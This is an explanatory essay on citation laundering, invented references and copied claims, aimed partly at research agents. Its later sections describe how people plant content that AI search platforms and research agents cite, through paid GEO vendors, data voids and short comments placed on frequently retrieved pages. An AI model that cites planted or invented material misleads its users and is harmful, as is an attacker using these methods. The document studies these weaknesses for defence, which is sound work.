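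Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true, and sorting citations into supportive and critical takes judgment. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for only 17 percent of the papers, though these included all the papers with original data. Still, the gap between 94 and 6 percent is so large that the central finding doesn't depend on fine distinctions.

### Nonsense in the journals

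A phrase can spread without a citation. Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks withdrawn research, reported in February on papers that mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. The phrase plausibly came from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, printed in two columns. One column contained "vegetative cell wall" and the other "electron microscopy", and software that read across both columns would have joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy".

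A translation error apparently also put the phrase into some Iranian papers. Mind Matters' *A brand new type of glitch* reports 22 affected papers, of which one had been retracted and one corrected. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. Authors rarely cite a source for the name of a standard method, so there may be no chain of references linking these papers, only the shared wording.

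The invented eye condition "bixonimania" shows how a journal can make an obvious joke look respectable. According to Smithsonian Magazine, in early 2024 a team led by the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström put two blog posts about it on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". His listed employer, Asteria Horizon University, does not exist, and the acknowledgments included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

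Within months, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity were describing bixonimania as a real condition. A peer-reviewed article in the journal *Cureus* then cited one of the preprints as evidence of an emerging condition, and the journal retracted the article on March 30, 2026. In an interview transcribed on FindTube, Osmanovic Thunström said that the mention in the journal had made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. Confirming this would take a controlled comparison.

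Anyone who read either preprint to the end could see that it was a joke, but someone who saw only the *Cureus* article would have found an ordinary reference to a paper by a researcher with an unfamiliar name. The preprint server has since taken both papers down, which stops them from fooling new readers but also removes the jokes that revealed the hoax. An agent that comes across the name in an old blog post today may find a broken link instead of the best evidence of the hoax.

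### What language models add

In all these cases except the microscope, a person first made the false or exaggerated claim. A language model can supply both a claim and a source for it, including a web address that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected more than 200,000 links from AI answers to two sets of research questions. Most of the links came from three models answering 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields, but the comparison between research agents and simpler systems uses about 23,000 links from ten models.

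The researchers requested each page. If the request failed, they looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. They called a dead link "stale" if the archive had a copy from any date and "hallucinated", or invented, if it had none. By this measure, each model invented between 3 and 13 percent of its links. The table compares the two research agents with the eight models that only added a web search to their answers.

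| System | Links | Invented | Stale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Both research agents | 15,430 | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Eight models with web search | 7,839 | 4.8% | 2.0% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links at higher rates than simpler models, but the agents' combined rate of 10.7 percent mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than six of the eight simpler models did. Because the study covered only two agents and their results differed so much, it is better evidence about those two products than about research agents in general. Newer systems have since overtaken both.

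The number of links matters as well as the share that are invented. Google's agent gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report contained around 15 invented ones. OpenAI's gave about 41, of which one or two were invented. Rao and colleagues suggest that a model writing a long report may combine parts of the addresses of pages it has retrieved into plausible new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may have been limited to links it had visited. They couldn't inspect either system to check.

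Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, which seems too confident. They left out pages that blocked their automated requests, which could hide some invented links. But they also counted a real page as invented if it went offline before the archive saved it, which pushes the estimate up.

Checking links before publishing can remove most of the dead ones. The researchers gave three models a program that tests links and looks them up in the archive, and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that it had already flagged.

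A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, as with the nine citations about timing in the myositis literature. Liu, Zhang and Liang's 2023 audit of AI search engines, which Rao and colleagues cite, found that the sources fully supported only 51.5 percent of sentences.

Invented references have also reached published research. Rao and colleagues cite work by Sakai and colleagues, who found more than ten times as many in computational linguistics papers from 2025 as in those from 2024. The reference list of such a paper looks like any other, and a research agent that retrieves the paper may copy an invented reference into a second document without trying to open the cited source. Finding out how often this happens would take a separate study, since Rao and colleagues examined the links that models produced and did not follow them into later documents.

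Models may make laundering worse even when the references they recall are real. Algaba and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues also cite, found that 90 percent of the valid references that models generated were among the most-cited 10 percent of papers. A model with this bias would have picked the popular myositis papers and missed the neglected ones.

There is already some evidence that AI systems cite text written by other AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written online encyclopedia, in October 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited it nine times across more than a dozen questions in tests by the *Guardian*, whose report Ammon News reprinted in January 2026 as *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. The topics included the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force and the biography of the historian Richard Evans. In *Is Wikipedia's End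 Near?*, Rahul M (2026) noted that the citations appeared selectively, on obscure or sensitive subjects. An agent may find few other pages on such subjects to compare.

Reporters chose the questions, so the nine citations don't show how often ChatGPT relied on Grokipedia in ordinary use. An agent that finds a claim on Grokipedia has to work out where the site got it, as it would for a claim on the AI-powered site factually.co.

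### Tracing a claim back

An agent can look for the original source of a claim by working backward from the page where it found it.

1. Write down the exact claim, including how strongly the author states it. "May come first" and "comes first" are different claims.
2. Open the cited page and find the passage. If the passage is weaker than the claim, continue with the weaker version. If there is no such passage, the citation gives no support.
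3. Check whether this is an original source, with its own access to the fact. If it is, the chain is complete. If the author cites somebody else, go back to step 2 with that source.
4. Find out when the claim first appeared on each page, using archived copies and revision histories. If a page contained the claim before its cited source existed, the citation came later and may be part of a loop.
5. If a page gives no source, search for its most distinctive wording, names or numbers, and look for the oldest match.
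6. Search separately for original data on the question, using words that don't assume the claim is true.

In step 4, comparing the dates of the current page and its source can give the wrong answer. In 2007 somebody added a sentence to Wikipedia's article on rabbits saying that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Editors removed the sentence in 2010, and it returned in 2015 with a source dated 2011. An agent that compared only the 2015 sentence with the 2011 source would think the source came first. To see that the source might have copied Wikipedia, the agent would have to find the 2007 version, as the linguist Ben Zimmer did when he traced the word in 2023. The "page age" in search results would not help it do this.

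In step 5, mistakes and oddly precise details make the best search terms. Many people could independently write that a third of patients recovered, but few would arrive at 34.7 percent without copying it or using the same data. A search for the mistaken phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" can find papers that repeat it even if none of them cites another. Chatbots often change the phrasing when they rewrite a page, so numbers, names and dates are probably safer search terms than whole sentences.

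Step 6 is for cases like the myositis papers. The first five steps lead only to sources that somebody chose to cite or copy, so an agent following them would probably have found the four supportive papers but not the six that conflicted with them. For the same reason, many pages that pass the first five steps may still rest on the work of one laboratory, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

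### What a dead end means

Sometimes an agent follows a chain of citations without reaching an original source. A link may be broken, a cited page may not contain the claim, or the oldest page may assert it without support. The claim may still be true, but the agent has not found support for it in that chain and should not count the citations it followed as evidence that somebody checked the fact.

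A broken link is especially weak evidence that a reference was invented, because real pages often disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared. In their own data, about 65 percent of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent pointed to pages that had once existed. An agent that finds a dead link should look for an archived copy, then search for the title and author in case the page has moved. If it finds nothing, the reference may well be invented. Even then, another source could support the claim.

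A dead end should lower the agent's confidence more if a true claim would probably have left a record that the agent could find. Suppose an agent gives even odds that MacMasters invented the toaster in 1893, then finds no mention of him from before 2012. If the agent would find no such mention for 10 percent of real inventors and 95 percent of fictitious ones, the likelihood ratio is 10/95, or about 0.11, and the probability falls from 50 percent to about 10 percent.

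Suppose the claim is that a villager's grandmother made toast on a homemade electric grill in 1893. The agent would probably find no record even if the story were true. If its search would fail 90 percent of the time for a true story and 95 percent of the time for a false one, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95, and a failed search lowers the probability that the story is true only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. The agent should report that it could not trace the story and leave open whether it happened.

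## How much is it worth when several pages agree?

An agent that finds the same claim on five pages may see little need to trace its origin, since five publishers seem unlikely to make the same mistake. Philosophers have debated this problem about people, asking whether an outsider has any more reason to accept one person's belief when a second person shares it.

### Does a follower's opinion count?

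Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who can't judge a technical dispute and wants to side with the larger group of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once the novice knows what the guru thinks, the followers' opinions add no information. But the followers are as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same beliefs, so a novice who counted every reliable opinion would mistakenly give each of them full weight.

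Goldman shows this with the likelihood ratio. If X and Y both believe a claim, the ratio for the two beliefs together is

> [P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y believes it | X does, true) / P(Y believes it | X does, false)]

The left-hand fraction is the value of X's belief alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y adds. If Y always follows X, both probabilities on the right are 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if it follows X only 40 percent of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. So a site that republishes 40 percent of a news agency's stories, whether or not they are true, can't confirm any of them.

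Y's belief adds evidence to X's only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. Y might have separate access to the fact, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y might have heard the claim from X but checked it, and would have rejected it if the check had failed. A newspaper that picks up a rival's story adds evidence if it phones the witness, but not if it only rewrites the story.

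Independent sources can still agree most of the time. If two people are each right five times in six, they will agree on a yes-or-no question at least two-thirds of the time, even if they work separately. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) explains that two people are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one person's answer doesn't help us predict the other's.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. He argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. He also gives a qualified defense of counting experts.

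Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that people who rely on others often do so critically. Barnett illustrates Lackey's argument with a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer on a logic exam. If Chad checks the answer first, his agreement is evidence, because he might have found a mistake. Even if he only considers whether Beth is good at logic, his copying shows that he judged her reliable. Lackey agrees that Chad's answer adds no evidence if he copies blindly, but she attributes this to his irrationality, so she sees no need for a principle about dependence.

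Barnett replies with a case in which everybody is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, and one person, Dawn, tells it from the chicken's head movements. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, an outsider should think male and female about equally likely. Anyone who knew one strut-watcher's verdict could predict all the others, so the millions of verdicts together deserve only as much weight as one.

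This test also explains what is right in Lackey's objection. If Chad sometimes corrects Beth's mistakes, we can't be sure in advance that he will agree with her, so his agreement counts for something. But whether he agrees has to depend on whether she is right. If Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer whenever he gets a six, we can't be sure he will agree, but his answers add nothing to hers.

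John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who doesn't know how experts reached their views may treat those views as independent until there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often take ideas from the same third person. His answer seems even stronger for web pages, because copying a page takes far less work than checking a fact.

### What five agreeing pages add up to

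Suppose a page would state a claim with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so, as in the earlier example, one page raises the probability that the claim is true from 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) to 50 percent. Five independent pages raise it to 99.6 percent (odds of 1/4 × 4⁵ = 256 to 1). If the other four pages are copies of the first, the probability stays at 50 percent.

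Most real cases lie somewhere between these. Suppose the author of each later page copies the first page with probability 0.9 and otherwise looks into the matter independently. Then, given that the first page states the claim,

> P(later page states it | true) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98
>
> P(later page states it | false) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

Each later page has a ratio of 0.98/0.92, or about 1.07, and all five pages together bring the probability to about 56 percent. About 22 later pages would add as much evidence as one more independent page.

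| Chance that each later author copies | Likelihood ratio of each later page | Probability after five agreeing pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 2.93 | 98.7% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 83.5% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 56% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

The table assumes that each author decides separately whether to copy. In practice authors often copy together, for example when a company sends all of them the same press release. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that all five pages repeat one press release and that all five are independent. Then

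> P(all five state it | true) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.564
>
> P(all five state it | false) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.100

The ratio is about 5.6 and the probability is 58 percent, far below the 83.5 percent in the table, although the chance that any given page is a copy is 50 percent in both cases. Five independent pages would all state a true claim only about a third of the time, so complete agreement suggests a common source. In this example, it raises the chance that the pages share a press release from 50 to 83 percent. Adding more agreeing pages can even lower the probability that the claim is true, which here peaks at 61 percent with three pages and then falls back toward 50.

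These figures apply only if the agent would also have seen any pages that left the claim out. If the agent's query contained the claim, the agreement is worth even less.

The same arithmetic shows why an agent shouldn't simply side with the majority. If two independent pages denied the claim, each with a ratio of 1/4, they would outweigh the five copies and lower the probability to about 6 percent.

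### How copying shows in the content

Pages often don't reveal where a claim came from, but shared errors can suggest copying. If two students give the same strange wrong answer in an exam, they have probably copied, whereas the same correct answers may only mean that both studied. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a formula for websites that list facts.

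Their default settings assume that an independent site gets 20 percent of its facts wrong, that each fact has 100 equally likely wrong values, and that a copier takes 80 percent of its values from the other site. These assumptions give the following probabilities for a single fact.

| What the two sites give | If they are independent | If one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
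| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.0004 | 0.160 | × 400 |
| Different values | 0.360 | 0.072 | ÷ 5 |

Good sites agree on true values anyway, so a shared truth is weak evidence of copying. A shared falsehood is strong evidence because two independent sites would both have to be wrong and then pick the same wrong value out of 100. For several facts, the formula is

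> P(copying | data) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − a)/a) × ((1 − e)/(1 − e + ce))ᵗ × (e/(cn + e − ce))ᶠ × (1/(1 − c))ᵈ]

*a* is the prior probability of copying, *e* is the error rate, *c* is the share of values that a copier copies, and *n* is the number of possible wrong values. The exponents *t*, *f* and *d* are the numbers of shared true values, shared false values and differences.

Suppose two hypothetical travel sites each list ten details about a town, and the chance that one copied the other starts at 20 percent. If they agree on all ten details and all are correct, that chance rises to 61 percent. If they agree on eight correct details and differ on the other two, it falls to 4 percent. If they agree on eight correct details and one wrong one, and differ on the tenth, it rises to 99 percent.

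The factor of 400 depends on there being many possible wrong values. With only two, it drops to about 8. Popular mistakes are also weak evidence of copying, since many people may use the same outdated address independently.

To use the formula, an agent has to know which values are false, but that is usually what it is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues get around this with a program that estimates which sites copy, discounts the copies, and takes a new vote on each fact. It then repeats the process, using the results of the vote to estimate the copying again.

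They illustrate this with five sites that list the employers of five computer scientists. Site 1 is right about all five. Site 3 is wrong about three, and sites 4 and 5 copy from it and add some errors, so a majority vote gets three people wrong. In the first round, the program calculates the probability of copying as 87 percent for sites 1 and 2 and 99 percent for sites 3, 4 and 5. After it removes most of the weight of the copied votes, all the values that sites 1 and 2 share appear true, and their probability of copying drops to 18 percent. Sites 3, 4 and 5 still share false values, so their probabilities stay at 97 percent or more. The program now gets four of the five employers right. A version that also gives more weight to accurate sites gets all five.

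The program still counts a suspected copy, because a copier may have checked or added some facts, but it reduces the page's vote by the estimated chance that the value was copied. If three sites give the same value and there is a 40 percent chance of copying between each pair, they count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46 votes, or about 2.1 in total.

The researchers also tested the method on real listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 computer science books. A majority vote got the authors right for 71 percent of the books. Weighting stores by estimated accuracy alone got 79 percent right, and looking for copying alone got 83 percent. Using both, and allowing for similar spellings, got 89 percent. A vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right for just 58 percent, so wide reliance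 on a source is a poor sign of its accuracy.

A deliberate deceiver can beat this kind of detection. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sites, 1,000 falsifiers could not overturn one true value when all but one of them copied a single false source exactly. But four falsifiers were enough when one published a list that was accurate except for the false value and the other three copied only 80 percent of it. The method also needs sources that, like bookstores, cover many of the same facts, and news articles often don't. An agent could extract and compare the names, dates and figures in a set of articles, but the articles will often share too few facts for it to be sure.

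### Shared errors without copying

Pages can also share an error even if their authors never saw each other's work. Suppose two site owners ask the same language model when a local festival began, and both get the same wrong year. Tracing citations would find no link between their pages. But the pages are like Barnett's strut-watchers, because anyone who knew the model's usual answer could have predicted what both would say. An agent should therefore count them as one source.

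The copying formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly, so if there are 100 possible wrong values, two mistaken sites match only 1 percent of the time. A model's wrong answers may be much more concentrated. If it gives one particular wrong year in 70 percent of its mistakes, two mistaken pages it wrote will match at least 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The formula would then wrongly indicate copying, but the agent would still be right to discount the pages' agreement.

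If about a third of English pages contain machine-written text, as Visokay and colleagues estimated, a random set of five has a 54 percent chance of including at least two. Those pages may still have independent facts, because different models may have written them, or people may have supplied the facts and used a model only for the wording. A page also becomes more independent if its author checks the model's answer against original records, such as a town's. Using another company's model should help less than checking records, since companies train their models on much of the same web text. To measure how much it helps, researchers can ask models the same obscure questions many times and compare how often wrong answers match within one model and between models.

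People who rely on the same material have a milder form of this problem. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe two experts who separately read a new book in their field and accept its conclusion. Their agreement is worth more than one expert's opinion, because either of them might have noticed a flaw. But if the book rests on false data that no reader could detect, both will be wrong.

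### What language models do with repeated claims

A research agent may not do this arithmetic at all and may simply react to the pages it finds. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, choose between conflicting sources. The models came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

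The researchers built 7,440 conflict pairs about fictional people, places, products and other things, so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each pair contained two tables that differed only in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model chose A or B as the correct value. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer, first without sources and then with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person. They showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favor an answer because of its position.

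All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of them ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking is a reasonable starting point for an agent, but it would mislead the agent in cases like the Casio watch, where a respected broadcaster gave the wrong release year.

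The models' ranking of sources broke down when the weaker source's claim appeared twice. The researchers presented conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users in three ways and measured how far the models moved from their original preference.

| How the social media claim appeared | Accounts making the claim | Copies of the table | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two tables from different accounts | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
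| One table naming both accounts | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| Two tables from the same account | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

Every model switched to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same account. When two accounts shared one table, the models stayed with the government's claim. The likelihood ratio implies nearly the opposite, because repeating a table from the same account adds no evidence, whereas a second account might be a second source.

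The researchers told the models to judge the credibility of the sources and to ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

The researchers had more success with retraining. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original gave without repetition. They used only newspapers and private persons as sources in training, then tested the model on government agencies and social media users. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when a table from a government source was set against one with no source. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. Against social media users, the effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

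These experiments show a weakness in how models read, but they probably overstate the danger for current research agents. The models were small or are now old, and they had to answer without reasoning or searching first. Real pages also rarely repeat each other word for word. Extra false documents have had only a small effect on agents that write long reports.

However, research agents can create repetition when they divide their work. If three subagents read the same page and each reports its claim, the lead agent sees the claim three times. The single-table result suggests writing each claim once in the agent's notes and listing the sources beneath it. The agent would still have to work out which sources are independent.

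### Do people discount copies?

People make a related mistake, which psychologists call the illusion of consensus. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave participants invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles that predicted growth, each citing a different expert, and a fifth that disagreed. A second group read the same mix, but all four positive articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

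Compared with the third group, citing four experts raised confidence in growth by 15 points on a 100-point scale, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most participants could remember which experts the articles had cited, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. Even among people who had just said that separate sources were more believable, four experts raised confidence only slightly more than one did (20 points against 14), and the difference was not significant. With about 40 people in each group, though, the test could have missed a real effect.

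These participants may not have been entirely irrational. If four journalists all choose to quote the same expert, that is some evidence that the expert is good, as Lackey's argument about vetted sources suggests. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues report that participants in their earlier work often gave this kind of reason. But it justifies treating one expert as worth nearly as much as four only if the journalists' choices are almost as much evidence about the claim as three more expert opinions would be.

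People did much better when the claim was about something a witness could see. In another experiment by Yousif and colleagues, the articles reported that students had or had not seen a bear on a school campus. Several separate witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but one witness quoted in several articles raised it by only 4. It is easier to see that four reports of one sighting count as one piece of evidence than to see that four articles about the economy may rest on one person's forecast.

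Later studies found that people differ in how much they value independent sources, and that the number of repetitions matters. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 US adults judged 60 claims after reading social media posts. Most were insensitive to whether the posters had used the same sources, but some found independent agreement more persuasive. Connor Desai and colleagues showed people up to ten posts supporting one side of a debate about genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited different experts or the same one. After that, confidence kept rising only when posts cited new experts. The experiments by Schuster and colleagues repeated a claim only once, so they can't show whether further repetitions from the same source would also stop affecting language models.

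## How easily can someone plant material that agents will cite?

If a language model trusts a claim more after reading it twice, anyone who wants the claim believed has a reason to publish it in several places. Planted content is material that somebody publishes so that search systems or agents will find and repeat it. Its sources include governments, hoaxers, and marketers who sell generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing content so that AI search systems cite it. GEO includes rewriting a hotel's website so that chatbots quote the right check-in time, but also paying for fake praise of a company on forums.

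In the simplest public test, described in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published one article on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. ChatGPT and Google's AI soon repeated his claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Some answers suggested that the article might be a joke, so he added a line saying it was not satire.

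In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that his site gets little traffic. It didn't need much, because he had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data on searches for the topic show a flat line. This is an example of a data void, a query with so little reliable material available that anything published can fill the results.

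### Ten AI search platforms

A joke on one website can't show how often AI agents cite planted material. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten AI search platforms in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. Four of the platforms serve mainly English speakers (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity), and six are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen.

In March 2026 the researchers put 120 questions about products, software, news and opinions to each platform. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The 20 domains that each platform cited most accounted for between 20.5 percent (DeepSeek) and 70.8 percent (Baidu's Wenxin) of its citations. These domains differed a lot between platforms, and some platforms disproportionately cited sites owned by the company that runs them. Baidu's domains made up 24.4 percent of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their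 share on the other platforms.

On average, 8.2 of the ten domains each AI platform cited most accepted posts from ordinary users. The researchers also tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them. So an agent can't assume that somebody vets what a domain publishes just because AI systems cite it often.

In April they published 27 articles, covering three topics on each of nine sites that the platforms already cited often. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers so that the researchers could recognize their material in an answer. They then questioned all ten platforms every day for a week.

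| Topic of the articles | Platforms that cited them | Later answers that cited them | Later answers with a marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| An opinion in an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns include a platform's answers only from the day it first cited an article, so they exclude every platform that never did. Of all 1,004 answers, 17.5 percent cited an article and 7.5 percent contained a marker. If each topic accounted for about a third of the answers, the platforms cited the articles in roughly 39 percent of answers about the invented concept, 9 percent of those about the product and 5 percent of those about the opinion, which is a wider gap than the table shows.

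Platforms sometimes cited an article without repeating its content. After finding the articles about the invented concept, Perplexity cited them in 37 percent of its answers but never repeated a marker, while Doubao repeated one in 66 percent. Repeating a marker doesn't show that the platform endorsed the claim, since the answer may have attributed the claim to the article or expressed doubt about it.

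Planting material also worked with other invented topics. The researchers made up ten more, including foods, shops and places, and put one post about each on three sites. At least three platforms picked up nine of the ten topics. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4 percent cited one of the posts.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. For five little-known places, Liu and colleagues published one article on a site the platforms often cited and a matching one on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site outperformed its match in all five cases. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts to get cited, and a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week even with 40. Germain's personal site did far better with one page. He was already a published journalist, which may have helped, and perhaps no other page on the web answered the question he had made up.

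Posting more on a favored site also seemed to increase citations, with diminishing returns. One post led to 24 citations and 20 posts led to 128, but each number of posts was tested with a different invented topic, so the topics may explain part of the difference.

The researchers deleted the 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao kept citing the ones about the invented concept until the test ended four days later.

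### What fourteen dollars bought

Liu and colleagues also looked at companies that sell this as a service. They found 13 GEO providers, with advertised entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. As a test, they then hired a vendor that agreed, for $14, to promote PedoSAT, an imaging technique the researchers had invented.

Within 28 minutes of payment, 13 posts about PedoSAT appeared on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them in an answer that contained the invented details. No platform had produced those details before the purchase.

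This was a single purchase from one vendor, and one platform cited the result. It shows that someone can buy a place in an AI answer for the price of a lunch, but not how often buyers would succeed. The vendor also had about as easy a subject as possible, a harmless technique that nobody had heard of. The researchers avoided health, finance and politics for ethical reasons, so their figures don't cover the subjects where planting would do the most harm.

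### What makes a data void

The newness of a subject doesn't fully explain whether planting works. The invented product was as new as the invented concept, but only three platforms cited it. The questions may explain the difference. Only the planted articles described the invented concept, while an agent asked which product to buy could also use reviews of real products. A data void is a gap in the material for a particular query, so even a well-covered subject can contain many. Liu and colleagues caution that their topics differed in several ways at once, so they can't say which difference mattered.

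A void weakens evidence by raising the bottom half of the likelihood ratio. Leaving honest mistakes aside, a page with a false claim reaches the agent only if somebody planted it and the search system picked it up:

> P(page | claim false) = P(somebody planted it) × P(system picks it up | planted)

Suppose the agent would find a page stating the claim 60 percent of the time if the claim were true. Suppose also a 50 percent chance that somebody would plant the claim if it were false, as there might be for praise of a diet pill. With the rough pickup rates above, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/(0.5 × 0.05) = 24 where plenty of other material exists, and 0.6/(0.5 × 0.39), or about 3, in a void.

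If the chance of planting is only 1 percent because nobody gains from the claim, the ratio in the void rises to about 154, though honest mistakes would make it much lower in practice. An agent that finds a lone page on an obscure subject should ask who would gain from inventing it. A lone page about the hatching season of a rare beetle is probably fine, since nobody is likely to gain from making it up.

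### Old pages that anyone can edit

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the many searches a research agent runs for each question often lead back to the same few pages. Running more searches than a chatbot, which runs one or two, may therefore make the agent less resistant to planted material than one would expect.

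Researchers gave 176 questions to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including canceling a cable subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch. User-generated pages, on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17 to 23 percent of the URLs the agents retrieved. The researchers chose topics where people rely on forum advice and where someone could profit from cheating, so the share would probably be lower for an average question.

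For commercial agents, only the citations were visible. Gemini Deep Research gave 12.1 percent of its citations to user-generated pages, while OpenAI Deep Research gave 0.4 percent, or three citations in 176 reports. This large gap suggests that heavy reliance on such pages results from how a company builds its agent and is avoidable.

The agents returned to some pages repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products, and Gemini's agent cited a video about canceling Xfinity, an internet service, 19 times. Somebody who wants to influence answers on a subject therefore doesn't have to guess what users will ask, because a comment on a frequently retrieved page could reach many of them.

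Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such a comment without changing any real page. Their software intercepted search results before they reached the open-source agents. Whenever a chosen page appeared, the software added about 13 words recommending something that didn't exist, such as an Austin restaurant called Sol Azteca. The table shows what happened when they altered one page in this way for each group of questions.

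| Agent | Runs in which the altered page appeared | Reports that named the invented item | Reports that named it when the page appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The 38 to 51 percent range in the paper's abstract comes from the last column. A user would care more about the middle column, since it includes the runs in which the page never turned up.

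In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with a planted passage of about 130 words at the end. The passage made up less than 4 percent of everything they retrieved, but the invented item appeared in 18 to 31 percent of reports. The rate also varied by subject. When an altered page appeared, the agents named an invented roadside assistance service in 45 to 100 percent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 percent.

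These rates don't carry over directly to the agents that people use now. All three open-source agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In the first test, the planted words always appeared in the search snippet, but a real search engine might have shown a different part of the page. A moderator might also have deleted the comment before an agent read it. However, the rates might have been higher if the researchers hadn't put the planted text at the end of each page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

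After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognized that people were already trying to plant material there for agents to cite, and they changed their rules. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions drawn from supplement forums, and Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports.

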